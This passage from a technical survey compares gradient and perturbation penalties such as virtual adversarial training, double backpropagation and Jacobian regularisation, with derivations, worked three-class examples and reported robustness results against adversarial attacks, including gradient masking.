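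Suzuki and Sato instead replace added noise with transformations that should preserve the class, such as shifting, stretching or recolouring an image. They search for the transformation parameters φ that change the prediction most. VAT is the special case in which the transformation adds φ to the image. The power iteration still works as long as the transformed image is differentiable in φ and some value of φ leaves the image unchanged. On the crescents, the transformation was a rotation along each crescent combined with noise, and the decision boundary followed the gap. However, this rotation implicitly uses the labels, since it depends on which crescent a point belongs to. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, where they used general image transformations, Suzuki and Sato report significantly better accuracy than VAT.

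#### Re-evaluation and data augmentation

In 2018, Avital Oliver and colleagues compared several semi-supervised methods using the same network and the same amount of tuning. VAT did well, and Suzuki and Sato describe its results there as state of the art. But Oliver and colleagues found that earlier papers had often underestimated how accurate a network could be when trained on the labelled images alone. Accuracy could also fall substantially if the unlabelled images included classes missing from the labelled ones.

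Methods based on image transformations soon became more accurate than VAT. In 2017 the two were about equal on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels. Miyato and colleagues measured an error of 11.36% for VAT with shifted and mirrored copies of the training images, or 10.55% with the entropy term, while a competing method that used stronger random distortions had 11.29%. In 2020, Kihyuk Sohn and colleagues reported an error of about 5% with only 250 labels for their method FixMatch, though with a different network.

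FixMatch uses the network's prediction for a slightly altered image as the training target for a heavily distorted copy, provided the prediction is confident enough. Like VAT, it holds the target fixed, but it does not search for the worst perturbation. Its likely advantage is that people choose the distortions using their knowledge of images. Moving an object a few pixels can change an image by a large Euclidean distance without changing its class. VAT cannot use an ε that large, because other perturbations of the same length would change the class.

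VAT is still used where suitable transformations are less obvious. In *CPDA*, Ott and Mutschler (2026) classify sensor recordings, such as movement data from phones that people carry. The classifier is trained on labelled recordings but has to work on other people or devices, for which only unlabelled recordings are available. Their main method matches the distributions of the network's internal features in the two sets, class by class, using the network's own predictions as labels for the second set. They add a VAT loss on both sets to make these predictions more stable.

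On a dataset of human activities, the new method reached 81.82% accuracy with a convolutional network, compared with 80.11% for DIRT-T, a 2018 method that combines VAT with an entropy term. With an 18-layer residual network, the new method reached 67.79% and DIRT-T 67.89%. The new method combines VAT with several other terms, so these figures do not show how much VAT contributes.

### Adversarial Lipschitz regularisation

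VAT's search can also find pairs of inputs that violate a limit on the Lipschitz constant. Terjék (2019) uses it this way in *Adversarial Lipschitz Regularization*. For each input x, he penalises the positive part of

(the largest value of |f(x) − f(x + r)| / ‖r‖ over r) − K,

where K is now the permitted Lipschitz constant. An input adds nothing to the penalty if the network changes slowly enough around it. VAT is nearly a special case, with K = 0 and a perturbation of fixed length. The remaining difference is that a Lipschitz constant requires a proper distance between outputs, whereas the KL divergence depends on the order of its arguments.

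Terjék's main application is the Wasserstein generative adversarial network, in which one network generates images and another, the critic, learns to tell them from real ones. The critic's Lipschitz constant must be at most 1. Earlier work tried to enforce this by penalising the ratio above for random pairs of inputs, but that worked well only on toy data, so researchers penalised the critic's gradient instead. Terjék argues that random pairs are too far from the pairs with the largest ratio. When he used one step of power iteration to find better pairs, the direct penalty worked on CIFAR-10. It gave a Fréchet inception distance, which is lower when generated images resemble real ones more closely, of 12.96, compared with 15.42 for his own implementation of a gradient penalty.

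The penalty didn't fully enforce the limit, since the critic's gradient norms settled at about 5 rather than 1. On faces of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, its best distance was 14.65, worse than the original gradient penalty's 8.69. Terjék suggests this may be because others had tuned the model for the original penalty.

He also tried a variant of VAT on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, replacing the KL divergence with the squared difference between logits and drawing the perturbation's length at random between 1 and 10. Test accuracy rose from 82.46% to 83.54%. With squared logit differences, H is proportional to JᵀJ instead of JᵀFJ, so the penalty no longer shrinks on confident examples. This may have helped, but the random lengths could also explain the one-point gain.

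### Perturbing the embeddings of words

Words cannot change by a small amount, so VAT for text perturbs their embeddings, the lists of numbers that a language model first turns each word or piece of a word into. A slightly perturbed embedding generally does not correspond to any real word. VAT therefore makes the model smooth around the embeddings, which is not quite the same as making it insensitive to rewording.

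Because the model learns its embeddings, training can lower the VAT loss by enlarging them and shrinking the next layer's weights to match, a scaling problem like that of the contractive autoencoder. When Miyato, Andrew Dai and Ian Goodfellow applied VAT to text in 2016, they normalised the embeddings to prevent this.

In 2020, Haoming Jiang and colleagues used a similar penalty in SMART, a method for fine-tuning large language models, or training them further for a particular task. These models have far more parameters than the task has examples, so they overfit easily. To make the model smooth in its input, SMART searches for the small change in the embeddings that most alters the output, then penalises the difference between the original and altered outputs. It measures this difference by adding the KL divergences in both directions, so the order of the outputs doesn't matter. A second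 term keeps each update from changing the model's predictions too much.

#### Reinforcement learning with reworded instructions

In *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR*, Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to models that answer questions about images. Reinforcement learning can train such a model by rewarding answers that a program verifies as correct. They found that the resulting gains can disappear when the instructions are reworded.

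Their method, PIRL, perturbs only the embeddings of the instructions, within a fixed Euclidean distance, and leaves the image and the question unchanged. It searches for the perturbation that most lowers the expected reward, whereas VAT searches for the one that most changes the prediction. A penalty then measures the divergence between the model's predictions for each token with and without the perturbation. As in VAT, the unperturbed prediction is frozen, but PIRL measures the divergence from the perturbed prediction to the unperturbed one, the reverse of VAT.

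The table shows the percentage accuracy of a seven-billion-parameter model on questions about pathology images, with the original instructions and with reworded ones.

| Training | Original wording | Reworded |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 43.0 | 42.4 |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 48.1 | 41.4 |
| The same with five wordings | 45.8 | 43.2 |
| PIRL | 49.3 | 48.5 |

PIRL also trains on five wordings and uses a more detailed reward, so the perturbation may not be responsible for the improvement. Rewording exam questions lowered accuracy by 2.3 points after standard reinforcement learning, raised it by 0.6 points after PIRL, and did not change it after training with the five wordings and the more detailed reward but no perturbation. Tang and colleagues treat differences of up to 1.5 points as inconclusive and acknowledge that their experiment does not isolate the perturbation's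 contribution.

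## How the penalties relate to one another

The methods described so far differ in the quantity they keep flat, which can be the loss, the logits, the predicted distribution or a learned code. They also differ in whether the penalty depends on the correct label and whether it averages the network's sensitivity over all directions or measures it in the worst direction. Some penalties use only derivatives at the input, as if the perturbation were infinitesimal, while others compare the quantity at two points a finite distance apart.

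| Method | Kept flat | Penalty uses labels | Directions | Perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double backpropagation | Loss | Yes | Makes no difference | Infinitesimal |
| Jacobian penalty on logits | Logits | No | Averaged | Infinitesimal |
| Jacobian penalty on probabilities | Predicted distribution | No | Averaged | Infinitesimal |
| Contractive autoencoder | Code | No | Averaged | Infinitesimal |
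| Random input noise | Loss | Yes | Averaged | Finite |
| Adversarial training | Loss | Yes | Worst | Finite |
| Random perturbation training (RPT) | Predicted distribution | No | Averaged | Finite |
| Virtual adversarial training (VAT) | Predicted distribution | No | Worst | Finite |

The choice of direction makes no difference to double backpropagation because the loss is a single number with a single gradient g. The squared slope is ‖g‖² in the steepest direction and averages ‖g‖²/d over random directions, where d is the number of inputs. The two differ only by the constant factor d, which the penalty weight λ can absorb. With several outputs, the worst case and the average may not differ by a constant factor.

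### Drawing the label from the prediction

Double backpropagation uses labels and RPT does not, but a small change to the first gives the second. Suppose that, instead of taking the label from the training set, one draws it at random from the network's own prediction p. The label vector y then has mean p and covariance diag(p) − ppᵀ, which is the Fisher matrix F. The average double backpropagation penalty is therefore

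E‖Jᵀ(p − y)‖² = tr(Jᵀ E[(p − y)(p − y)ᵀ] J) = tr(JᵀFJ),

where J is the Jacobian of the logits. The matrix JᵀFJ is H, the Hessian of the KL divergence that VAT uses to find its perturbation. *The Adversarial Attack and Detection under the Fisher Information Metric* (2018) gives the matrix version of this identity: averaged over labels drawn from the prediction, the outer product of the loss gradient with itself equals that Hessian. Taking the trace of both sides gives the equation above. *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (2026) describes the same matrix as a covariance of the logits' gradients, weighted by the predicted probabilities.

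The identity explains why the double backpropagation penalty shrinks faster than the VAT penalty on examples that the network fits well. With two classes, a logit gap of slope 20 and a probability of 0.999 for the correct class, the penalty is 0.0004 for the correct label and 399 for the wrong one. The average weighted by the predicted probabilities is 0.40. Nearly all of it comes from the wrong label, which double backpropagation leaves out because it uses only the true label.

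If the predicted probabilities were accurate, the training labels would behave like samples from the predicted distribution, and ordinary double backpropagation would penalise the trace on average. A network that has fitted its training set is far from meeting this condition, because it assigns nearly all the probability to each image's single label.

Random labels would also let double backpropagation use unlabelled images without extra computation per step. But the penalty would be very noisy. In the example, 999 draws in 1,000 would give almost no penalty and the remaining one would give an enormous penalty.

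Training on noisy inputs fits into the same scheme. The Hessian of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the input is

JᵀFJ + Σₖ (pₖ − yₖ)Hₖ,

where Hₖ is the Hessian of logit k. Only the sum depends on the label, and it averages to zero over labels drawn from p. In a ReLU network the sum is zero for every label, as long as the noise doesn't carry the input across a kink. Noise of variance σ² then adds (σ²/2) tr(JᵀFJ) to the loss whatever the label is, even though the method trains on labels.

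### Trace and largest eigenvalue

RPT and VAT both start from ½rᵀHr, the second-order expansion of the divergence for a perturbation r. If r has length ε and a random direction, the average of rrᵀ is (ε²/d)I, so the average penalty is

½ tr(H E[rrᵀ]) = (ε²/2d) tr H.

This penalty equals the noise penalty for a ReLU network when ε² = dσ². Miyato and colleagues showed that for the worst r of the same length, the penalty is ½ε²λ₁, where λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue of H.

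The ratio of the VAT penalty to the RPT penalty is dλ₁/tr H. With C classes, this ratio lies between d/(C − 1) and d, because H has at most C − 1 nonzero eigenvalues.

With two classes, H has at most one nonzero eigenvalue, so its trace and its largest eigenvalue are equal. To second order, RPT and VAT then differ only by the factor d, which a larger α could offset. RPT failed on two circles in a 2015 toy experiment, but that experiment had only two classes, so the difference between the trace and the largest eigenvalue cannot explain the failure. More likely causes are the weaker penalty, the noisier gradients and the finite size of the perturbations.

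*Defending Against Adversarial Attacks by Suppressing the Largest Eigenvalue of Fisher Information* (2019) proposes penalising the largest eigenvalue, then substitutes the trace, which is easier to compute and never smaller. To avoid a matrix with a row for every pixel, it also takes derivatives with respect to a much shorter vector s inside the network instead of the input. This second substitution changes the penalty much more, because it leaves out how steeply s depends on the input. If s is the vector of logits, for example, the matrix is F itself and its trace is 1 − Σpₖ², so the penalty discourages uncertain predictions. Making the logits ten times as steep at a given input, with the same prediction there, multiplies tr H by 100 but leaves this trace unchanged.

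### An example with three classes

A linear classifier with two inputs and logits 2x₁, x₂ and 0 gives each class a probability of one third at x = (0, 0). The Jacobian J has rows (2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), whose mean is (2/3, 1/3). At a uniform prediction, the loss gradient for a label is this mean minus the label's own row, which gives (−4/3, 1/3), (2/3, −2/3) and (2/3, 1/3) for the three labels. The average of the outer products of these gradients is H, which has rows (8/9, −2/9) and (−2/9, 2/9) and eigenvalues 0.956 and 0.155.

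| Penalty | Expression | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Jacobian of the logits | tr(JᵀJ) | 5 |
| Jacobian of the probabilities | tr(JᵀF²J) | 10/27 ≈ 0.37 |
| Double backpropagation, label 1 | ‖Jᵀ(p − y)‖² | 17/9 ≈ 1.89 |
| Double backpropagation, label 2 | ‖Jᵀ(p − y)‖² | 8/9 ≈ 0.89 |
| Double backpropagation, label 3 | ‖Jᵀ(p − y)‖² | 5/9 ≈ 0.56 |
| Mean over the three labels | tr(JᵀFJ) | 10/9 ≈ 1.11 |
| RPT, to second order | (ε²/4) tr(JᵀFJ) | 0.278ε² |
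| VAT, to second order | (ε²/2)λ₁ | 0.478ε² |

If training reduced the smaller eigenvalue of H to zero and left the larger one alone, the RPT penalty would fall by 14% and the VAT penalty would not change. VAT therefore penalises only the most sensitive direction until another becomes equally sensitive.

The penalty on the logits is the largest, partly because it includes changes that do not affect the prediction. Adding (3, 3) to every row of J adds the same amount to the change in all three logits when the input moves, and the softmax cancels this addition. The squared Frobenius norm rises from 5 to 77, but every other value in the table stays the same.

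A small logit Jacobian guarantees that the other penalties are small. No eigenvalue of F exceeds ½, so tr(JᵀFJ) is at most half of ‖J‖²_F. The double backpropagation penalty is at most twice ‖J‖²_F. The converse does not hold, because F is nearly zero when predictions are confident.

### What changes when the perturbation is large

For small ε, the adversarial training penalty is proportional to ε, while the VAT penalty is proportional to ε² because its divergence has zero gradient at the unperturbed input.

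VAT loses this squared form as ε grows. Let gₖ be the loss gradient that the input would have if its label were k. If the logits are linear throughout the ball of radius ε, the divergence for a perturbation r is exactly

log Σₖ pₖ exp(−gₖ·r).

Each exponent is at most ε times the longest gradient, and the weights pₖ sum to one, which gives an upper bound on the VAT loss V(x). Keeping a single term of the sum and pointing r against its gradient gives a lower bound:

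maxₖ (ε‖gₖ‖ + log pₖ) ≤ V(x) ≤ ε maxₖ ‖gₖ‖.

For large ε, V is therefore roughly ε times an unsquared gradient norm, as in adversarial training, except that V uses the label with the longest gradient. In the three-class example with ε = 10, V lies between 12.6 and 13.7, while the second-order formula gives 47.8. On CIFAR-10, VAT worked best with very large ε, so the unsquared form may describe it better in practice than the eigenvalue does. But a deep network's logits are not linear over such distances, so neither formula is reliable there.

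The lower bound also shows that an unlikely label k starts to matter once ε‖gₖ‖ exceeds −log pₖ. The largest eigenvalue of H does not show this. *Understanding Adversarial Behavior of DNNs by Disentangling Non-Robust and Robust Components* (2019) argues that this eigenvalue determines how a model behaves under attack near a given input. However, a two-class model with a logit gap of slope 2 and a confidence of 0.9 has an eigenvalue of 0.36, and one with slope 20 and a confidence of 0.999 has an eigenvalue of 0.40. These are nearly equal, but the decision boundaries are 1.10 and 0.35 away from the input, because the eigenvalue describes perturbations too small to reach either boundary.

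### From a flat code to a flat classifier

A contractive autoencoder's penalty concerns the code, and a classifier that reads the code adds its own slope. By the chain rule, the logit Jacobian is J = J_c J_f, where J_f is the encoder's Jacobian and J_c is the Jacobian of the logits with respect to the code. Hence

‖J‖_F ≤ ‖J_c‖₂ ‖J_f‖_F,

where ‖J_c‖₂ is the spectral norm. If the two factors on the right are 2 and 0.5, then ‖J‖_F is at most 1 and the trace of H is at most ½.

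A flat encoder does not limit the slope of the whole network unless the classifier's Jacobian, J_c, is also limited. For example, an encoder of slope 0.1 followed by a classifier of slope 50 has a total slope of 5. Ordinary training can favour such a steep classifier if the codes of two classes lie close together. When the classifier is one linear layer, J_c is its weight matrix, so weight decay on that layer restrains J_c. Rifai and colleagues applied their penalty before the labelled training, which could then change both the encoder's Jacobian and J_c.

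A flat encoder is not necessary either, since the classifier may ignore a code entry that changes steeply with the input.

### Earlier attempts at a single framework

#### Gradient penalties from a worst-case loss

Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015), in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, start from the problem of minimising the largest loss within a distance σ of each input. Replacing the loss with its first-order expansion gives the dual-norm penalty of one-step adversarial training. Their family includes the maximum, Euclidean and L1 norms. Under the L1 norm, the worst perturbation changes only the most sensitive pixel. They believed theirs was the first general method to penalise the loss's input gradient in complex models, although Drucker and Le Cun had published one in 1991.

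The derivation is exact if the loss is linear within the ball and is a first-order approximation otherwise. Lyu and colleagues say that the original problem is hard even for linear regression. Linear regression with a single output is easy, because the largest value of |t − w·(x + δ)| is |t − w·x| plus σ times the dual norm of w. The difficulty comes from having several outputs, because the perturbation that most affects one output may not be the one that most affects the others.

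For the Euclidean case, they also claim a link to random noise at second order. They replace the Hessian of the loss with ∇ℓ∇ℓᵀ, which makes the second-order term (σ²/2)‖∇ℓ‖², and compare this with the trace of the Hessian that Gaussian noise produces. For the cross-entropy loss ℓ = −log p_c, where p_c is the probability of the correct class, the true Hessian is

∇ℓ∇ℓᵀ − ∇²p_c/p_c,

so the replacement drops the curvature of the probability. That curvature matters even when the logits are linear. With two classes, a slope of 20 and p_c = 0.5, both versions give 100. At p_c = 0.999 the true value is 0.40 and the replacement gives 0.0004. The dropped term does vanish on average if the label comes from the network's own prediction, because the probabilities always sum to one and their second derivatives cancel. The replacement is thus correct for random labels but can be a thousand times too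 small for the true one.

Their experiments give little evidence about which norm is best. A convolutional network misclassified 0.45% of MNIST test images when trained without perturbations, 0.41% when trained with maximum-norm perturbations and 0.39% with Euclidean-norm ones. The difference between the two norms is two images. They tested robustness with Gaussian noise, not with adversarial examples.

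#### DataGrad

In *Unifying Adversarial Training Algorithms with Flexible Deep Data Gradient Regularization*, Ororbia and colleagues (2016) propose DataGrad, a backpropagation algorithm for a wide range of penalties on the loss's input gradient. They regard several kinds of adversarial training as approximate ways of minimising such a penalty. Varga and colleagues point out that DataGrad's formula is the same as double backpropagation's, and that Ororbia and colleagues did not use it directly in their experiments. The experiments instead used a finite-difference approximation, penalising the change in the loss between an image and an adversarially perturbed copy.

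Adding the unsquared change in loss, ℓ(x′) − ℓ(x), to the ordinary loss ℓ(x) with weight λ gives (1 − λ)ℓ(x) + λℓ(x′), where x is the original image and x′ is the perturbed one. This is exactly a mixture of ordinary and adversarial training, but it matches a gradient penalty only to first order in the perturbation.

Ororbia and colleagues say that their approach also helps explain the 2015 version of VAT. The connection requires the gradients for all possible labels, not just one. The gradient of VAT's divergence is zero at every input, so the penalty is second-order. It is proportional to the largest eigenvalue of the average of gₖgₖᵀ, weighted by the predicted probabilities, where gₖ is the gradient for label k. No single label's gradient determines that eigenvalue.

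#### Adversarial training as an operator norm

*Understanding Regularization by Virtual Adversarial Training, Ladder Networks and Others* (Abbas, Kivinen and Raiko, 2016) studies the Euclidean distance between a network's outputs at a clean input and at a nearby point, which may be random or adversarial. The paper describes penalising this distance as a random estimate of the penalty on the Jacobian's Frobenius norm. This is right for random directions, since ‖Jr‖² averages ε²‖J‖²_F/d, but an adversarial direction gives ε² times the squared spectral norm. In the three-class example, the random average is 2.5ε² and the adversarial value is 4ε².

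Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, develop the adversarial case. The (p, q) operator norm of J is the largest value of ‖Jv‖_q over all v with ‖v‖_p = 1, and the spectral norm is the case p = q = 2. Their theorem concerns adversarial training that uses projected gradient steps within a p-norm ball to increase the q-norm distance between the clean and perturbed logits. It says that this is equivalent to penalising the (p, q) operator norm of J at each training point, if

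- the ball lies inside a single linear region of a ReLU network;
- the step size tends to infinity, so that each step forgets the previous position and goes to the edge of the ball;
- p and q are each 1, 2 or infinity.

Most of the result follows from the first condition, because inside one linear region f(x + r) − f(x) is exactly Jr, so its largest norm is ε times the operator norm of J. The theorem also shows that the attack then takes the same steps as a power iteration for this norm, but it does not guarantee that the iteration finds the maximum. For maximum-norm perturbations and Euclidean output distances, computing the operator norm is NP-hard, so no fast method is likely to exist for the general case. The attack and the regulariser would then follow the same steps and could both miss the true worst case.

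The adversarial loss in the theorem compares two outputs and does not use the correct label, so it is closer to VAT with logit distances than to standard adversarial training. With cross-entropy, the first-order attack direction is Jᵀ(p − y), which depends on the label. In the three-class example, the most sensitive input direction of J is (1, 0), but the loss gradient for label 2 points along (1, −1), 45 degrees away. Roth and colleagues analyse the cross-entropy attack separately, but their theorem does not cover that attack.

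They argue that penalties on the loss gradient and one-step attacks protect poorly against iterative attacks, because a single backward pass may not find the most sensitive direction. They also expect Frobenius penalties to do worse than spectral ones, though they wrongly describe the Frobenius norm as the sum of the singular values, when it is the square root of the sum of their squares. Their argument needs only that the Frobenius norm is an upper bound on the spectral norm, which is true, but with ten outputs it is at most √10 (about 3.2) times as large.

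To test the correspondence, they trained some CIFAR-10 networks with adversarial training and others with a penalty on the Jacobian's spectral norm, tuned to give the same accuracy on clean images. Both kinds were about equally robust to a ten-step attack, and their Jacobians had much smaller singular values than an ordinary network's. Penalising the spectral norms of the weight matrices, which bounds the slope everywhere, had almost no effect on robustness or the singular values. The similar robustness of the first two methods is what the theorem predicts, though it does not show that they learn the same function.

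The perturbations in these experiments were too large to stay inside one linear region. Roth and colleagues argue that the correspondence holds approximately as long as the Jacobian stays nearly constant within the ball. They found that it did in networks trained with either method, up to the perturbation size used in training, but that it varied much more in ordinary networks. Training therefore helps create this condition, so the theorem probably describes a network better late in adversarial training than at the start.

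## Robustness to adversarial examples

A gradient penalty reduces the network's gradient with respect to its input at the training points, but an attacker moves an image a finite distance. The penalty protects the network only if the gradient stays small over that distance.

### The distance to a wrong answer

As before, let ℓ₀ be the loss below which a classifier is certain to be right. If the loss rises from x in a straight line in its steepest direction, an attacker has to move the image a distance of

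(ℓ₀ − ℓ(x)) / ‖∇ℓ(x)‖⋆

to reach ℓ₀. Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018), in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, use the version for logits, which divides the gap between two logits by the length of the gap's gradient, as in the margin argument for Jacobian penalties. This is the main argument for using gradient penalties against attacks.

The estimate leaves out curvature. Suppose ℓ₀ − ℓ(x) = 1 and the loss rises by gt + ½ct² after a step of length t, where g is the slope at x and c is the curvature. The table gives the distance at which the loss reaches ℓ₀.

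| Slope g | c = 0 (the estimate) | c = 2 | c = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.618 | 0.0951 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.951 | 0.0995 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.995 | 0.1000 |

Dividing the slope by 100 multiplies the estimate by 100, but the true distance grows by only 61% when c = 2 and by 5% when c = 200. The true distance cannot exceed √(2/c), even when the slope is zero.

In trained networks, the slope changes between an image and the decision boundary. Jakubovitz and Giryes measured the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian at MNIST images, then again after an attack had moved the images just far enough to change the prediction. The average norm rose by 75% with a Jacobian penalty, from 0.0315 to 0.055, and by 34% without one, from 0.14 to 0.188. The penalised network was still much flatter at the attacked images, so the penalty had an effect beyond the original images, but the effect was proportionally smaller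 there.

### A function that is flat at every training point

In an extreme case, the penalty can be zero and give no protection. Suppose a classifier has one input x and a logit gap of 100x between two classes, so it chooses the first class when x is positive. The training points are at ±0.05, ±0.15, ±0.25 and so on. At x = 0.05, the gap is 5 and its slope is 100, so the estimated distance to the boundary is 0.05, which is correct.

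If the classifier first rounds x to the nearest training point and then applies the same formula, it becomes a step function. Its output and loss at every training point are unchanged, but all its derivatives there are zero, so the double backpropagation and Jacobian penalties are both zero. The estimated distance from x = 0.05 to the decision boundary is now infinite, even though the boundary is still at 0.

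The staircase can also be worse than the straight line. Moving the jump between −0.05 and 0.05 from 0 to 0.049 changes neither the loss nor the penalty, but a perturbation of just over 0.001 then fools the classifier at x = 0.05. Penalising second derivatives at the training points would not help, since those are zero too.

A network can approximate such steps with steep sigmoid units. Varga and colleagues found that gradient descent had difficulty reaching functions like these, so ordinary training is unlikely to produce an exact staircase. But the penalty does nothing to prevent one, and milder versions occur.

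### Gradient masking

The staircase also defeats attacks that follow the gradient. The fast gradient sign method leaves x unchanged because the sign of a zero gradient is zero, so a researcher who used only this attack would report perfect robustness at every ε. This is an example of gradient masking, in which the local gradients are small or misleading but small perturbations can still change the prediction. In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine recent defences, found that seven relied on some form of gradient masking, and completely broke six of those seven.

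Defensive distillation can cause masking by accident. It trains one network, then trains a second on the first network's output probabilities. It divides the logits by a large number during training but not afterwards. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, used a divisor of 50. At test time the softmax therefore receives logits 50 times as large as in training, and it gives one class almost all the probability. On correctly classified images, p − y and the loss gradient nearly vanish. On MNIST the gradients usually underflowed to exactly zero, so the sign method returned the original images.

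Adversarial examples made for other networks exposed the problem by fooling the distilled network at least as easily as they fooled an undefended one. A targeted attack, which lowers the loss for a chosen wrong class, also worked, because p − y is large when y is a wrong label.

Attacks that do not use gradients are another check for gradient masking. For the staircase, an attacker could try random points within 0.06 of x = 0.05. On average, one in twelve lies below zero, where the classifier is wrong. For images, the Boundary attack starts from a misclassified image and moves it towards the original while keeping it misclassified. The Square attack changes random square patches and keeps the changes that bring the classifier closer to an error. Such attacks are usually weaker than gradient-based ones when the gradients are informative, so a defence that survives them could still be vulnerable.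 But if they succeed where a gradient-based attack fails, masking is the likely reason.

Since 2020, researchers have mostly used AutoAttack to test robustness. It combines four attacks: two versions of projected gradient descent, one of them targeted, a search for the nearest decision boundary, and the Square attack. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four fail. RobustBench, a public ranking of defences, uses AutoAttack as its standard test.

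### Results from 2017 to 2019

#### Double backpropagation on small images

Ross and Doshi-Velez trained small convolutional networks with double backpropagation on MNIST, grey-scale SVHN, and notMNIST, a set of letters in many fonts. They attacked each network with ordinary and targeted one-step sign attacks, then tested every network on the adversarial examples made for the others. They plotted the accuracies but did not tabulate them.

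At large perturbations, the penalised networks resisted transferred examples better than networks trained on sign attacks of size 0.3, but up to that size adversarial training was sometimes slightly better. The penalised networks still seemed vulnerable to examples made specifically for them, and those examples also fooled all the other networks. The penalty strength may have contributed to this pattern, since Ross and Doshi-Velez chose the value that did best against transferred attacks on validation images. They used no gradient-free attack.

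They also tested whether attacks that fooled a penalised network had really changed the digit. Eleven people looked at MNIST images that an attack had altered, a pixel or two at a time, until the network gave a chosen wrong answer. The participants saw the attacker's chosen digit in 16.4% of the images made to fool the penalised network, compared with 2.0% for the ordinary network. On SVHN, with a different attack, the figures were 46.3% and 40.0%. People would therefore make some of the penalised network's mistakes too, but on MNIST they would not make most of them.

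#### Jacobian penalties against DeepFool

Jakubovitz and Giryes first trained networks normally, then continued training with a penalty on the Frobenius norm of the logit Jacobian. This gave slightly better accuracy and robustness than using the penalty from the start. Their main test was DeepFool, an attack that treats the decision boundaries as flat, steps to the nearest one, and repeats until the prediction changes. The table gives test accuracy in per cent and the average length of the perturbation as a percentage of the image's length. The cross-Lipschitz penalty acts on the differences between the logits' gradients.

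| Training | MNIST accuracy | MNIST perturbation | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.08 | 20.7 | 88.79 | 1.21 |
| Adversarial | 99.03 | 22.4 | 88.88 | 1.23 |
| Double backpropagation | 99.25 | 23.4 | 88.56 | 1.43 |
| Cross-Lipschitz penalty | 98.64 | 29.0 | 88.91 | 2.08 |
| Jacobian penalty | 98.44 | 34.2 | 89.16 | 3.42 |
| Jacobian penalty and adversarial | 98.00 | 36.3 | 88.49 | 6.03 |

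On CIFAR-10, the Jacobian penalty nearly tripled the perturbation DeepFool needed to change the network's prediction, without reducing accuracy. It was also the best single method against the fast gradient sign method. However, DeepFool chooses its steps with the same first-order estimate that motivates the penalty. If the gradients are misleadingly small, its steps are too long and it returns a larger perturbation than necessary. Jakubovitz and Giryes did not test projected gradient descent, transferred examples or a gradient-free attack, so it is unclear from their results whether the penalty made the network more robust or only masked its gradients.

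The adversarial training in the table is also a weak baseline. The tests of how many perturbed images to include used DeepFool, which stops as soon as it crosses the decision boundary. When such images made up half of each MNIST batch, the average perturbation needed to fool the network fell to 18.7%, below that of the undefended network.

Penalising the Jacobian of an earlier layer worked less well. On MNIST, the perturbation needed to fool the network was 28.2% with the penalty on the last hidden layer and 23.2% with the penalty on the layer before it. The layers after the penalised one can compensate by becoming steeper, which also limits contractive encoders.

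#### Stronger attacks and ImageNet

Finlay and Oberman guarded more carefully against gradient masking. They attacked 1,000 test images per dataset with projected gradient descent, the Carlini–Wagner attack, the gradient-free Boundary attack, and LogBarrier, which does not depend only on the gradient near the original image. They kept the smallest successful perturbation for each image. Projected gradient descent found it for most images, but one of the other three attacks did better on a significant portion. The table gives CIFAR-10 test errors in per cent for maximum-norm attacks.

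| Training | Clean | 2/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.36 | 70.82 | 98.94 |
| Squared L1 penalty, λ = 0.1 | 6.45 | 24.92 | 70.41 |
| Squared L1 penalty, λ = 1 | 9.02 | 18.47 | 58.69 |
| Adversarial, 2/255 | 6.17 | 16.80 | 53.90 |
| Adversarial, 8/255 | 16.33 | 22.86 | 46.02 |

The penalty gives real robustness, because a gradient-free attack did not remove it. Finlay and Oberman call the penalty competitive with adversarial training and put the difference at about five points, which understates the gap for large perturbations. At 8/255, the better penalised network's error was 12.7 points higher than that of the network trained on attacks of the same size. However, the penalised network's clean error was 7.3 points lower, and it took less than half as long to train.

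For Euclidean attacks, the strongest penalty increased the average distance to a misclassified input from 0.12 to 0.81, compared with 0.74 for adversarial training at 8/255. But the network with the strongest penalty misclassified 20.31% of clean images, and the adversarially trained network was trained only on maximum-norm attacks.

On ImageNet, a prediction counted as an error when the correct class was not among the network's top five. The penalty with λ = 1 raised the clean error from 6.94% to 10.26% and reduced the error for perturbations of size 2/255 from 90.21% to 52.79%. At 8/255, the error was still 95.93%. There was no adversarially trained network for comparison because training one would have taken too long.

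#### Estimated bounds and real guarantees

For each image, Finlay and Oberman also computed their lower bound on the distance to a wrong answer. The bound would be a guarantee if they knew ω, the largest first-order error, exactly, but they had to estimate it by sampling perturbations and fitting a distribution to the largest errors found. The estimate was sometimes too low. At 8/255, the bound implied that at most 55.30% of images could be vulnerable for the network with λ = 1, but attacks reached 58.69%. A bound based on the estimated Lipschitz constant alone was useless in this norm because it allowed an error of 100%.

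Randomised smoothing gives a firmer guarantee, but for a different classifier, which takes a vote among the network's predictions for many noisy copies of an image. On CIFAR-10, the error was guaranteed to be at most 63% for perturbations within a Euclidean distance of 0.5 when the network was trained with the gradient penalty, compared with 92% for an undefended network. The bounds were 57% and 43% for networks that other researchers had trained for randomised smoothing.

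### Controlling more than the first derivative

If curvature makes the distance estimate inaccurate, one remedy is to penalise it. Jakubovitz and Giryes argue that a Jacobian penalty already does this. They approximate each logit's Hessian by the outer product of its gradient with itself. This approximation can fail completely for a linear logit, whose Hessian is zero even when its gradient is arbitrarily large.

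Seyed-Mohsen Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues proposed a direct penalty in 2018, in a method called CURE. It measures how much the loss gradient changes over a short step:

‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖²,

where z is a unit vector along the signs of the gradient and h is the step length. For small h this is about h²‖Hz‖², where H is the Hessian of the loss, so CURE penalises curvature in the direction that a maximum-norm attack would take first. It would still miss the staircase unless the step landed on a jump, because the gradient is zero on both sides.

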